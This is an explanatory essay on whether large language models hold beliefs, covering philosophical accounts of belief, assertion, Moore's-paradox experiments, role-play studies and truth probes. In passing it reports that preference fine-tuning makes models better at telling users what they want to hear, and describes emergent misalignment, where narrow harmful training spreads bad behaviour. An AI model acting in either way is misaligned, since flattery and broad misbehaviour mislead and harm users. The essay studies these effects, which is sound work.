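# Representing, Optimizing, Self-Monitoring and Believing in Large Language Models

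## Belief, and how a language model produces text

Belief is the attitude a person has toward something they take to be true. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When someone asks a current model for the capital of Spain, it will answer "Madrid", explain the answer on request, and use the fact in planning a trip. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this means the model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The disagreement is partly about the models, but much of it is about the word "belief", which philosophers had defined in competing ways for decades before language models existed.

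### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is the content of a statement. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid es la capital de España" express the same proposition, which is true or false no matter who states it. One person may believe a proposition, another may doubt it, and a third may hope it is true. Philosophers call these relations to a proposition propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a person, A an attitude and P a sentence expressing the proposition, as in "Ana believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain".

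Beliefs in this sense include everyday ones, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk, and people hold nearly all of them without thinking about them at the time. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, warn that ordinary speech can mislead here, because "I believe that" often signals either faith-like conviction or uncertainty, while the technical term implies neither. On the usual view, beliefs share a role in action, in that someone who believes a claim tends to act as if it were true.

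Wanting differs from believing because a desire can go unmet without anyone being mistaken. If Ana believes that Madrid is the capital and it is not, she is mistaken, but if she only wants it to be the capital, she is just disappointed. Shah and Velleman (2005) write in *Doxastic Deliberation* that a believer treats a proposition as true, while someone who desires it treats it as something to bring about.

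Supposing is closer to belief, since a person who supposes something also treats it as true for a while. Ana may suppose that Seville is the capital to see what would follow, then drop the supposition once it stops being useful to her argument, whether or not it is true. She would keep or give up a belief based on evidence. Shah and Velleman observe that someone deciding whether to believe that Madrid is the capital immediately has to ask whether Madrid is the capital, and only an answer to that question settles the matter. Deciding whether to suppose or imagine it does not require an answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, there is something wrong with believing that snow is black, but nothing wrong with imagining it.

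Pretending can look much like believing. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich discuss an experiment in which the psychologist Alan Leslie invited two-year-olds to a pretend tea party. The children "filled" two toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter then turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back, and asked which cup was empty. The children pointed to that cup, although both had been empty all along. They had reasoned sensibly from the false premise that both cups had been filled. To explain this, Nichols and Stich propose that the mind has a separate workspace for pretence, called the Possible World Box. Its representations can have the same content as beliefs, and the same inference mechanisms operate on them. If Nichols and Stich are right, reasoning correctly from a proposition does not by itself show that the reasoner believes it.

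Acceptance is the attitude that philosophers find hardest to separate from belief. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the classic description: to accept a proposition is to take it as a premise in practical deliberation and action. People often accept what they believe, but the two can part in either direction. A physicist may rest years of work on a theory without thinking it literally true. A careful climber may believe that a ladder is stable and still refuse to take its stability for granted until they have checked it. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, raises the case of a jury, whose verdict might declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they have voluntarily accepted. (Shah and Velleman use "acceptance" more broadly, for every attitude that regards a proposition as true, belief included. The narrower use is the common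 one.)

Belief also seems to come in degrees. A degree of belief is a number between 0, for certainty that a proposition is false, and 1, for certainty that it is true. The standard way to measure it is by betting. Suppose Ana thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. Her degree of belief that it is open is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and she should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that yields a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise. However, this number does not always determine whether a person simply believes something. Someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may put the chance of losing at 0.9999 and still regard the outcome as open, yet simply believe that their son is at school, even though their degree of belief in that is lower.

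### Four accounts of belief

These contrasts mark belief off from its neighbours. They leave unsettled what a believer must have, and here philosophers divide.

On the dispositional account, to believe something is to be ready to act, think and feel in the ways that people associate with that belief. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will say so in the right circumstances, go to the fridge when they want a beer, feel surprise if there is none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. No single one of these dispositions is necessary or sufficient. A stingy host who denies having beer because he wants to keep it still believes that it is there. The more closely a person fits the whole set, the more appropriate it is to say that they have the belief, and in some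 intermediate cases neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is quite right. Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as the feeling of surprise, which many other dispositionalists leave out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that on Schwitzgebel's version an AI system without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer.

The interpretationist account explains belief in terms of how an observer would make sense of behaviour. For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent, with beliefs and desires, captures patterns in its behaviour that would be hard to find from its physics or its design. For example, if a neighbour boards up the windows, stocks up on food and makes a round of phone calls, the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains all three. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter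 among speakers of a wholly unknown language, who has to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time. For him, a believer is anything that such an interpreter could succeed in interpreting. The account has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Dennett granted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs, and both philosophers allowed that two incompatible interpretations might fit a creature equally well, with no further fact about which is correct. David Chalmers's related but more cautious notion of quasi-belief requires only that a system's behaviour be interpretable as a believer's.

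Most contemporary philosophers of mind lean toward the representational account, on which a believer carries an inner representation of the proposition. The representation must also be available for drawing conclusions and for working out how to get what the believer wants. Philosophers often describe this role metaphorically by saying that the representation is in the "belief box". Fred Dretske's example of marine bacteria illustrates the difference between representing something and believing it. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them away from oxygen-rich water, which is toxic to them. On Dretske's view, the magnets represent a direction, but the bacteria have no beliefs because they lack a connected set of such representations acquired partly through learning. The representational account has difficulty with the beliefs that there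 are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven, and so on, because nobody stores all of them. The usual reply is that people implicitly believe whatever they can quickly derive from what they do store.

A fourth account, normativism, concerns the standard that a belief has to meet. Shah and Velleman hold that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, and that applying this standard is part of thinking of an attitude as a belief. They argue that the standard explains why people who ask themselves what to believe consider only whether the thing is true. A causal tendency for beliefs to follow the evidence cannot explain this, because the tendency must be loose enough to allow for wishful thinking. Normativism states only a necessary condition, so it can be combined with dispositions, interpretation or representation. Stronger notions of belief extend this concern with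 standards by also requiring a believer to stand by a proposition and give it up only for reasons.

### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network: many simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strengths are the model's weights. The network works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give its basic task as computing the probability of each possible next token from the tokens before it:

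P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The capital of Spain is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Madrid", a low one to "Lisbon" and a probability near zero to "aardvark". To produce text, a program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It produces a whole essay this way, one token at a time. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

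The model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that at this point carries information about that token alone. The embeddings then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, and a small network refines the result. The numbers at "capital" in "Spain's capital" therefore differ from those at "capital" in "venture capital". The model uses the last layer's numbers for the final token to compute its probabilities for what comes next. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, stress the difference between these numbers, called activations, and the weights. Activations are specific to one piece of processing, while the weights hold what the model has learned and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Someone searching for a model's belief about Madrid could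 therefore look in either its activations or its weights.

The weights get their values in training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer gives the network the beginning of a passage from an enormous collection of books, websites and code, and compares its prediction with the token that follows. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly so that the right token would have scored higher. A great many repetitions produce a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. The developer first trains it on examples of good replies, then on human preferences. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe this second step in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the model generates several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and further training makes highly rated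 kinds of answer more likely. A second model, trained to predict the ratings, usually takes over some of the rating. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear.

A model in use can draw only on its weights and on its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own replies so far. Herrmann and Levinstein note that each new conversation begins with the model in the same state and with no memory of earlier prompts. If a user persuades a model to say that the capital is Barcelona, that exchange has no effect on the next user's conversation. Chatbots that appear to remember earlier conversations rely on surrounding software that saves some of the text and puts it back into the window.

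Similar software can turn a model into an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an early example from 2023, a simulated town called Smallville whose inhabitants each ran on a language model. A program recorded each character's observations in a plain English file, selected the important entries, and had the model write a plan for the day. One character began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party. Agents can also act through tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the context window as text. This changes the evidence about belief, because an agent's output can do more than produce text, such as book a flight.

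### What a model may do with one proposition

A model can relate to the proposition that Madrid is the capital of Spain in at least six ways.

- **Write it.** The model completes a sentence or answers a question with those words. It will also write that the capital is Barcelona, if a user wants a story set in such a Spain.
- **Encode it as true.** The activations that the sentence produces may resemble those for other true statements and differ from those for false ones.
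- **Earn reward for it.** During fine-tuning, raters prefer the answer that names Madrid, and the training makes such answers more likely.
- **Act on it.** An agent with instructions to find a hotel in the Spanish capital searches in Madrid.
- **Report confidence in it.** The model writes that it is 99 percent sure.
- **Stand by it.** A user insists, without evidence, that the capital is Barcelona, and the model keeps to its answer.

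The accounts of belief weigh these facts differently. A representationalist will care most about the encoding and its effects on the rest of the system. An interpretationist will look at the answers and the hotel search, and may see no need to examine the network's internals. For a normativist, the reward raises a further question, because training would have worked the same way if the raters had preferred a false answer.

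People usually believe what they say, so a plain statement from a stranger is normally good evidence of what the stranger believes. But people can also say things without believing or understanding them. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, while explaining how people can act against what they apparently know, Aristotle observed that talking as if you know something doesn't prove that you know it. Drunk men recite the verses of Empedocles, and students who have just begun a science can string its phrases together without yet knowing it, because "it has to become part of themselves, and that takes time". He compared such talk to the speech of actors on a stage.

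A student who has memorised a list of European capitals for a test can write "Madrid" beside "Spain" and truthfully say she is sure of her answer. But if nobody has told her what a capital is, she won't know which city the Spanish government sits in. An actor who says "Madrid is the capital of Spain" on stage understands the line, but he would say "Valladolid" with equal conviction in a play set in 1603, when the court was there. He may also believe the line about Madrid. To find out, someone would have to ask him after the show, or see where he goes when he needs the Spanish foreign ministry.

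## Producing a statement versus vouching for it

When Ana tells a friend that Madrid is the capital of Spain, she produces a sentence and also vouches for its truth. If it turns out to be false, the friend can blame her. An actor who says the same line on stage produces the sentence without vouching for it. A language model also produces sentences, and some researchers think the way it produces them rules out vouching for them.

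### "It only predicts words"

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, makes an argument of this kind in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He starts from the fact that a model computes which words are likely to come next. A good model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". Readers know that the first answer is true because of something that happened on the Moon, while the second is true only in Tolkien's novels. According to Shanahan, this difference doesn't appear in what the model does, because both times it has predicted which words tend to follow which in human writing.

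Shanahan also gives an example that involves no fact. A model will continue "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", but it makes no sense to say that it knows *that twinkle twinkle little*. In the same way, he argues, finding "Burundi" likely after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He thinks fine-tuning changes little. If half the public adores a politician called Boris Frump and the other half despises him, a base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an insult. If raters prefer neutral answers, the fine-tuned model will call Frump "a well-known politician", but this shows only which likely words the raters approve of.

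The argument so far concerns the bare model, meaning the network and its weights. Shanahan treats the whole chatbot separately, and grants that it at least makes sense to ask whether the chatbot has beliefs. His answer was still no for the simple question-answering systems of 2022, because he holds that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world they are about. A person who thinks Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map or ask someone who has been there, but a simple chatbot had no such way to check. Shanahan did not think image input would automatically provide one, since a model might label a photograph "dog" because there is a kennel in it.

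Many readers took this as a proof that language models cannot have beliefs. Shanahan rejects that reading in a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He says his point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate without caveats, and that it becomes more appropriate as a system can do more. He imagines asking someone whether a pot on the other side of the room is full of water. The person can walk over, look inside and report back, and Shanahan sees the word as originally belonging to situations like this. A text-only chatbot is a long way from such situations, a system that can retrieve web pages and run code is somewhat closer, and one that controls a robot is closer still. If an agent looking for a hotel in Madrid discovers that its first choice has closed and picks another, it has adjusted to something it found out. By Shanahan's standard, the case against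 belief is weaker for such agents than for the chatbots he first wrote about.

Other writers do use word prediction to dismiss belief altogether. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to them in *Deflating Deflationism*, where they call such arguments debunking arguments and distinguish two versions. In the first, prediction already explains everything the model writes, so there is no need to mention beliefs. In the second, a model cannot have beliefs because it lacks something that belief requires, such as a history of conversation with other speakers.

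An argument that belief is superfluous has to pass two tests. First, the explanation that appeals to belief must compete with the one offered in its place, so that accepting one means giving up the other. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that they compete. Neurons firing can explain why Ana reached for her umbrella, and so can her belief that it was raining, and most people accept both explanations. Anyone who thinks that the arithmetic inside a network rules out belief must explain why the firing of neurons does not. Prediction does not obviously compete with reasoning either. To predict what follows "2 + 2 =", a system has to produce the answer to a sum, and one way to get good at this is to learn to add.

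Second, the debunking explanation must be the better of the two. It is simpler, because it mentions no mental states, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that simplicity only settles the choice when the explanations are otherwise equally good. "It predicted the next word" fits whatever a model writes, including nonsense, so it doesn't help us predict what the model will write. Crediting a model with an understanding of other people's beliefs does yield predictions, for instance that it will pass further tests of that understanding. Even if those predictions turn out to be wrong, the hypothesis has been informative.

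One version of the debunking argument is that models cannot have beliefs. They reply that researchers seldom know what belief requires, or know that models lack it. But they accept that some debunking arguments succeed. A model trained on many human descriptions of pain would write about pain whether or not it felt any, so its reports are poor evidence that it does.

The reply is an objection to the word "only". We can know that a network's task is to predict text without knowing how it performs that task. To predict well, a model must continue a biography of Armstrong differently from an essay about Frodo, and keeping track of which statements hold in the real world would help with that. Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. That is a claim about what happens inside the network, and the task alone does not establish it.

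However, refuting a bad argument that models lack beliefs does not show that they have them. Grzankowski and colleagues propose only, as a working hypothesis, that models sometimes have a minimal kind of belief. They call it F-belief, after the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and it requires no more than the representational account does. A system could have an F-belief about Madrid without ever vouching for it.

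### What an assertion asks of the speaker

In philosophy, an assertion is the act of putting something forward as true in one's own voice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion distinguishes the surface properties by which listeners recognise an assertion, such as an indicative verb, from the deeper properties that make it one. A chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has the surface properties, but there is little agreement about what the deeper ones are. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) groups theories of assertion by whether they define it through its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. Philosophers who favour norms disagree about which norm is right. Some say that people should assert only what they know, others only what they believe, or what they have good grounds for, or what is true.

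A puzzle that G. E. Moore described in 1942 shows that vouching for a statement involves more than producing the words. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing. Ana's friend can say that it is raining and that Ana doesn't believe it, and Ana can say that it was raining yesterday and that she didn't believe it. But it would be absurd for her to say this about herself now. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, or, on the view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes, as knowing it. The first half of the sentence therefore presents Ana as believing that it is raining, and the second half denies that she does. If she is just reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet, the absurdity disappears, because she is not vouching for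 either half.

Whether a chatbot can assert anything therefore depends on more than its grammar. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find considerable support for the view that it can. People use chatbots because the answers are informative often enough, and fine-tuning can make informing people part of the answers' purpose. Chatbots also write stories, ask questions and give warnings, and a false answer to a question counts as an error in a way that a false sentence in a story does not. When a user challenges an answer, a chatbot will often defend it, give reasons or withdraw it, much as a person would.

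The objections concern what lies behind this behaviour. On a classic account by the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker who asserts something intends to produce a belief in the listener, and intends the listener to recognise that intention and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. This is a demanding standard for a chatbot, and Williams and Bayne note that it may be too demanding for people, since adults often talk without working out what their listeners have in mind. A less demanding condition is that the speaker be capable of believing what it says. Liars meet this condition because they can believe things, even if they do not believe their lies.

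Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention settles which. They argue that every sentence needs an intention of this kind to fix its meaning, and that language models have none. On their view, a chatbot's sentence about Madrid expresses no proposition, although readers can still learn from it that Madrid is the capital. Williams and Bayne see some evidence against the claim that models have no suitable intentions. Researchers have found internal states that seem to represent a task, such as naming a country's capital, and could start or stop the task by altering those states. Such states play part of the role of an intention, though perhaps not the part that settles what a word like "bat" means.

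In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing and those it deals with can sanction it when it is wrong. They think base models fail the first requirement, while some fine-tuned models may meet it but fail the second. People can lose trust in a chatbot, and training on their ratings can make it more accurate. But losing trust is a sanction only if it is bad for the speaker, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think it is bad for current chatbots. They compare a chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. Enough complaints make the thermometer recalibrate itself, but they don't punish it.

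Someone else can be sanctioned for what a company's chatbot says. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German appeal court, in Hamm, held a medical practice liable for misleading statements by its website's chatbot and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. Philosophers speak of proxy assertion in such cases, where the chatbot produces the words and the practice answers for them. Proxy assertion works less well when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about the capital of Spain, because no person chose or approved the answer. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that proxies cannot fill this responsibility gap, and that the responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. People would then have to broaden their notion of responsibility or conclude that chatbots do not really speak.

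Williams and Bayne propose a category between asserting and not asserting, which they call proto-assertion. Their example is a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today. She is doing something like asserting, although she understands only part of what an adult would and has little sense of her reputation for accuracy. They suggest that chatbots also make proto-assertions, with different strengths and weaknesses. This seems a fair description of the mixed evidence, but it rests partly on the premise that chatbots have states somewhat like beliefs, so it cannot also be independent evidence that they do. Anyone who argues that a model believes what it asserts must first show that it asserts, and on most accounts asserting already requires the capacity to believe.

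### Testing models with Moore's paradox

Researchers can still test how well a model understands what assertion involves. Zheng, Cao and colleagues did so in October 2026 with 12 language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 (*Assertion and Belief*). They ran each model with and without reasoning, the setting in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They selected 200 simple propositions from candidates that a language model had generated, and turned each into three sentences. For "The side gate is closed", these were a sentence of Moore's kind ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a harmless one ("…but that's okay") and a contradiction ("…but it isn't"). The models read that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and had to answer whether it made sense.

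Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often and the contradictions least often, with Moore's sentences in between. People rank them the same way. The models could have learned this ranking from discussions of the paradox that contain the phrase "but I don't believe", so Zheng and colleagues reworded the sentences and put other material between the two halves. None of the model families accepted the altered versions more often.

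A second check used the same sentence in a story where Robin does not assert all of it. A teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says that the side gate is closed. She says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense, because she is reading out the first half and asserting only the second. The models' acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and by 40 without. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, so a general increase in leniency does not fully explain the change. Acceptance of a another control, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half is not on the worksheet, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. The models were therefore responding to which words Robin was vouching for.

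Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models reached these answers. A listener could work them out from what a speaker would say. In the mathematical model of conversation that they used, a listener who hears a sentence judges how likely each possible situation is by this rule:

L(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × S(sentence | situation)

Here P is how likely the situation was beforehand, and S is how likely a speaker in that situation is to say the sentence. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a speaker would never say the sentence in some situation, S is zero there, so a listener who hears the sentence should rule that situation out.

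The researchers described 12 situations, each specifying the facts, Robin's evidence, what she believed and whether she was asserting. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, they asked which situations she might be in, given what she had said. The first set of answers describes how the model represents a speaker, and the second describes how it represents a listener.

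As speakers, most models followed the norm of asserting only what one believes. In one situation, Robin has evidence that something is the case, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite, as when a glass skywalk has passed its inspections but still looks deadly to her. Nearly all the models had Robin assert that the skywalk was not safe, against her own evidence, and most ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is." Yet as listeners, the same models counted the skywalk situation as a possible explanation for that statement. With reasoning on, models as listeners accepted as possible between 27 and 58 percent of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted 2 to 34 percent. The listener matched the speaker throughout in only four of the 24 combinations of model and setting.

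When Robin simply asserted one of Moore's sentences, the models cited a rule in 70 percent of their written reasoning texts, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that a sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. When the context made the sentence acceptable, they usually reinterpreted it, for example by treating the first half as a report of some notes. In these texts, the models never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to assert. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule every time and followed it about half the time, wrongly rejecting the sentence. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how it reached an answer, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, but here it fits the mismatch between speakers and listeners.

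These models evidently know a good deal about assertion. They apply the idea to new sentences and mostly notice when someone is only reading aloud. Their recall of a rule matters less, since a person who had studied philosophy might recall it too. The study also does not report how closely people's answers as speakers and as listeners would match. The experiment cannot settle whether a model asserts anything itself, because every question was about Robin. A debate judge does not have to make a claim to tell which speakers have committed themselves to one. To find out whether a model vouches for its statements, researchers have to look at what happens to those statements after the model makes them.

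### Speaking in character

A model playing a character will state things that it would otherwise deny. If told to be Charles Darwin in 1882, it will talk about the aether, the invisible substance that physicists of his day thought carried light. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether role-play changes only what the model writes or also what it treats as true. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and the characters were ten historical figures and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

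For each character, they collected two kinds of false statement on similar topics. The character's contemporaries would have believed the first kind, such as the claim that the aether transmits light waves, and the character would have rejected the second. Both kinds should have benefited equally if role-play simply made a model careless about truth, but only the first kind should have benefited if role-play led the model to adopt the character's outlook.

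The researchers created the characters in several ways. They described the character in the model's instructions, put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the conversation, or fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, trained the model to prefer responses that fitted a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.

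They measured the effects in three ways. First, a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scored each false statement on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Second, they put a false claim into the model's previous reply, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and had another language model judge whether the first stood by the claim. Third, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. The results for Llama were as follows.

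| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The last row uses different false claims, and its probe score is for those that deny or praise historical atrocities.)

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered questions about their identity in character 98 percent of the time. Internally, however, the false claims of the period hardly moved toward the true end of the scale, and the models usually dropped them after one mild challenge. They often stayed in character while doing so, so that "Darwin" took back a claim that the real Darwin would have defended. The models did not give way on everything, since they stood by 65 percent of the true statements that the character would have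 accepted. They also did not treat all falsehoods alike, since they defended only 0.5 percent of those that the character would have rejected.

Open Character Training had a deeper effect. The trained models' rate of denying modern truths that the character could not have known was 37.5 percentage points higher than the original model's. They also defended most of the character's false beliefs, but only 13.5 percent of the falsehoods that the character would have rejected. Strong enough training can therefore make a role more than a performance. Still, the probe scores rose less than half as much as they did under emergent misalignment, even though the two kinds of model defended their claims about equally often. The effect on the probe was also weaker in the smaller model tested, Qwen 3 8B.

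Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for these measurements and do not claim that the models literally believe anything. Each measurement has a weakness. In the challenge test, the researchers wrote the claims into the model's replies, so a model that backed down was withdrawing words it had not chosen. The probe may respond to how plausible or common a statement is, and beliefs from an earlier century tend to sound more plausible than other falsehoods. The two measurements partly agree on individual statements. In the fine-tuned models, statements with a probe score one standard deviation below average survived the challenge about 7 percent of the time, compared with about 27 percent for statements one standard deviation above average.

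## Encoding that a statement is true

Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe to measure the effects of role-play. They assumed that a model's activations encode whether a statement is true, and that the probe responds to this encoding. Neither assumption is obvious, because a network can contain information without ever using it, and the information it does use may only correlate with truth.

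### Information, use and truth

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the gap between containing information and using it. Someone forecasts share prices very successfully by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he believes the opposite and keeps buying shares based on his own bad predictions. A researcher who extracts accurate answers from a network's activations may be in the same position as the forecaster.

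To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to alter that information and see whether the output changes to match. The best-known case is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves, without ever receiving the board. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts, researchers could reconstruct the board from the network's activations. When they altered the activations to encode a different position, but left the list of moves unchanged, the network predicted moves that were legal in the altered position. This is strong evidence that it uses its encoding of the board. The network also encoded discs more naturally as "mine" and "theirs" than as black and white, and once researchers looked for that distinction, even very simple methods could recover the board.

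To represent that a statement is true, a network needs more than a link between the concepts in it. It might use the link between Madrid and the capital of Spain to write geography answers, spy novels and crossword clues without marking anything as true. In their later paper on standards for belief, Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or gives it a level of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding adds that a representation must be able to misrepresent. A truth tag could do so by marking "Seville is the capital of Spain" as true.

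It would be easier to test a person's beliefs by offering them bets. A model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read and change all of a model's activations, which nobody can do with a human brain.

### How a truth probe works

The simplest truth probe is linear, which means it only multiplies and adds. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) built linear probes from 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every token, and they built a probe for each layer.

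1. They ran each statement through the model and recorded the 4,096 numbers at the final full stop, where attention can gather information from the whole sentence.
2. They subtracted the average of these numbers over all the training statements, which leaves only the differences between statements.
3. An algorithm looked for 4,096 weights that would make the weighted sum high for true statements and low for false ones.
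4. They tested the result on the 30 percent of statements that they had kept out of training.

The probe's estimate of the probability that a statement is true is:

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, μ is the average, and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1. A statement whose activations are 1.5 and 0.5 after subtracting the average has a sum of 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and σ(2.5) is about 0.92. A statement with −1 and 0.5 has a sum of −2.5 and gets about 0.08. We can also picture the weights as an arrow through the space of possible activations, pointing toward the true statements. Researchers call this arrow a truth direction.

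A powerful enough probe might compute the answers itself instead of finding them in the network. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) did this with probes that predict which answer the model DeepSeek-R1 will finally give to a multiple-choice question. A probe that could combine information from many tokens was right 88 percent of the time, but an identical one trained on random labels did no better than chance. The successful probe was therefore reading out information that the model had already computed. A linear probe was right only 32 percent of the time on the same task, so linear probes can also miss information that the network contains.

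To test whether the model uses a truth direction, researchers steer with it. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αw

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push is toward "true" or "false". If the model uses the direction to represent whether a statement is true, pushing its representation of "Paris is in France" toward "false" should make it call the statement false. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that interventions of this kind could change whether a model called a statement true or false.

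Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test that doesn't involve asking the model whether a statement is true. Someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model should recommend the umbrella. If a researcher shifts its encoding of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, the model should recommend the newspaper instead. This result would show that the encoding affects a practical decision, as a belief should.

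### Probes that found something else

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about five topics, such as animals and inventions, and found that they worked fairly well on a sixth topic. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model from Meta. The statements contained hardly any negations, so they wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes on those. The table gives the share of statements that the probes classified correctly. Random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

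| Statements in the test | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 60% | 63% | 57% |

The extra training covered the original statements behind the test sentences and several hundred negated statements about the other subject. Even so, the probes did only a little better than guessing.

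Results well below 50 percent mean that the probes often got negations backwards. A probe would do this if it had learned to detect whether the words in a sentence belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together even if the sentence also contains "doesn't". Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, and that may then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel.

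Adding negations to the training data removes one such coincidence, but many others are harder to remove. To label the data, researchers need statements that nobody disputes, which excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and even "France is hexagonal". Nearly every undisputed truth is also easy to check online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people who have heard of it. A probe that detected any of these properties would pass the same tests as one that detected truth.

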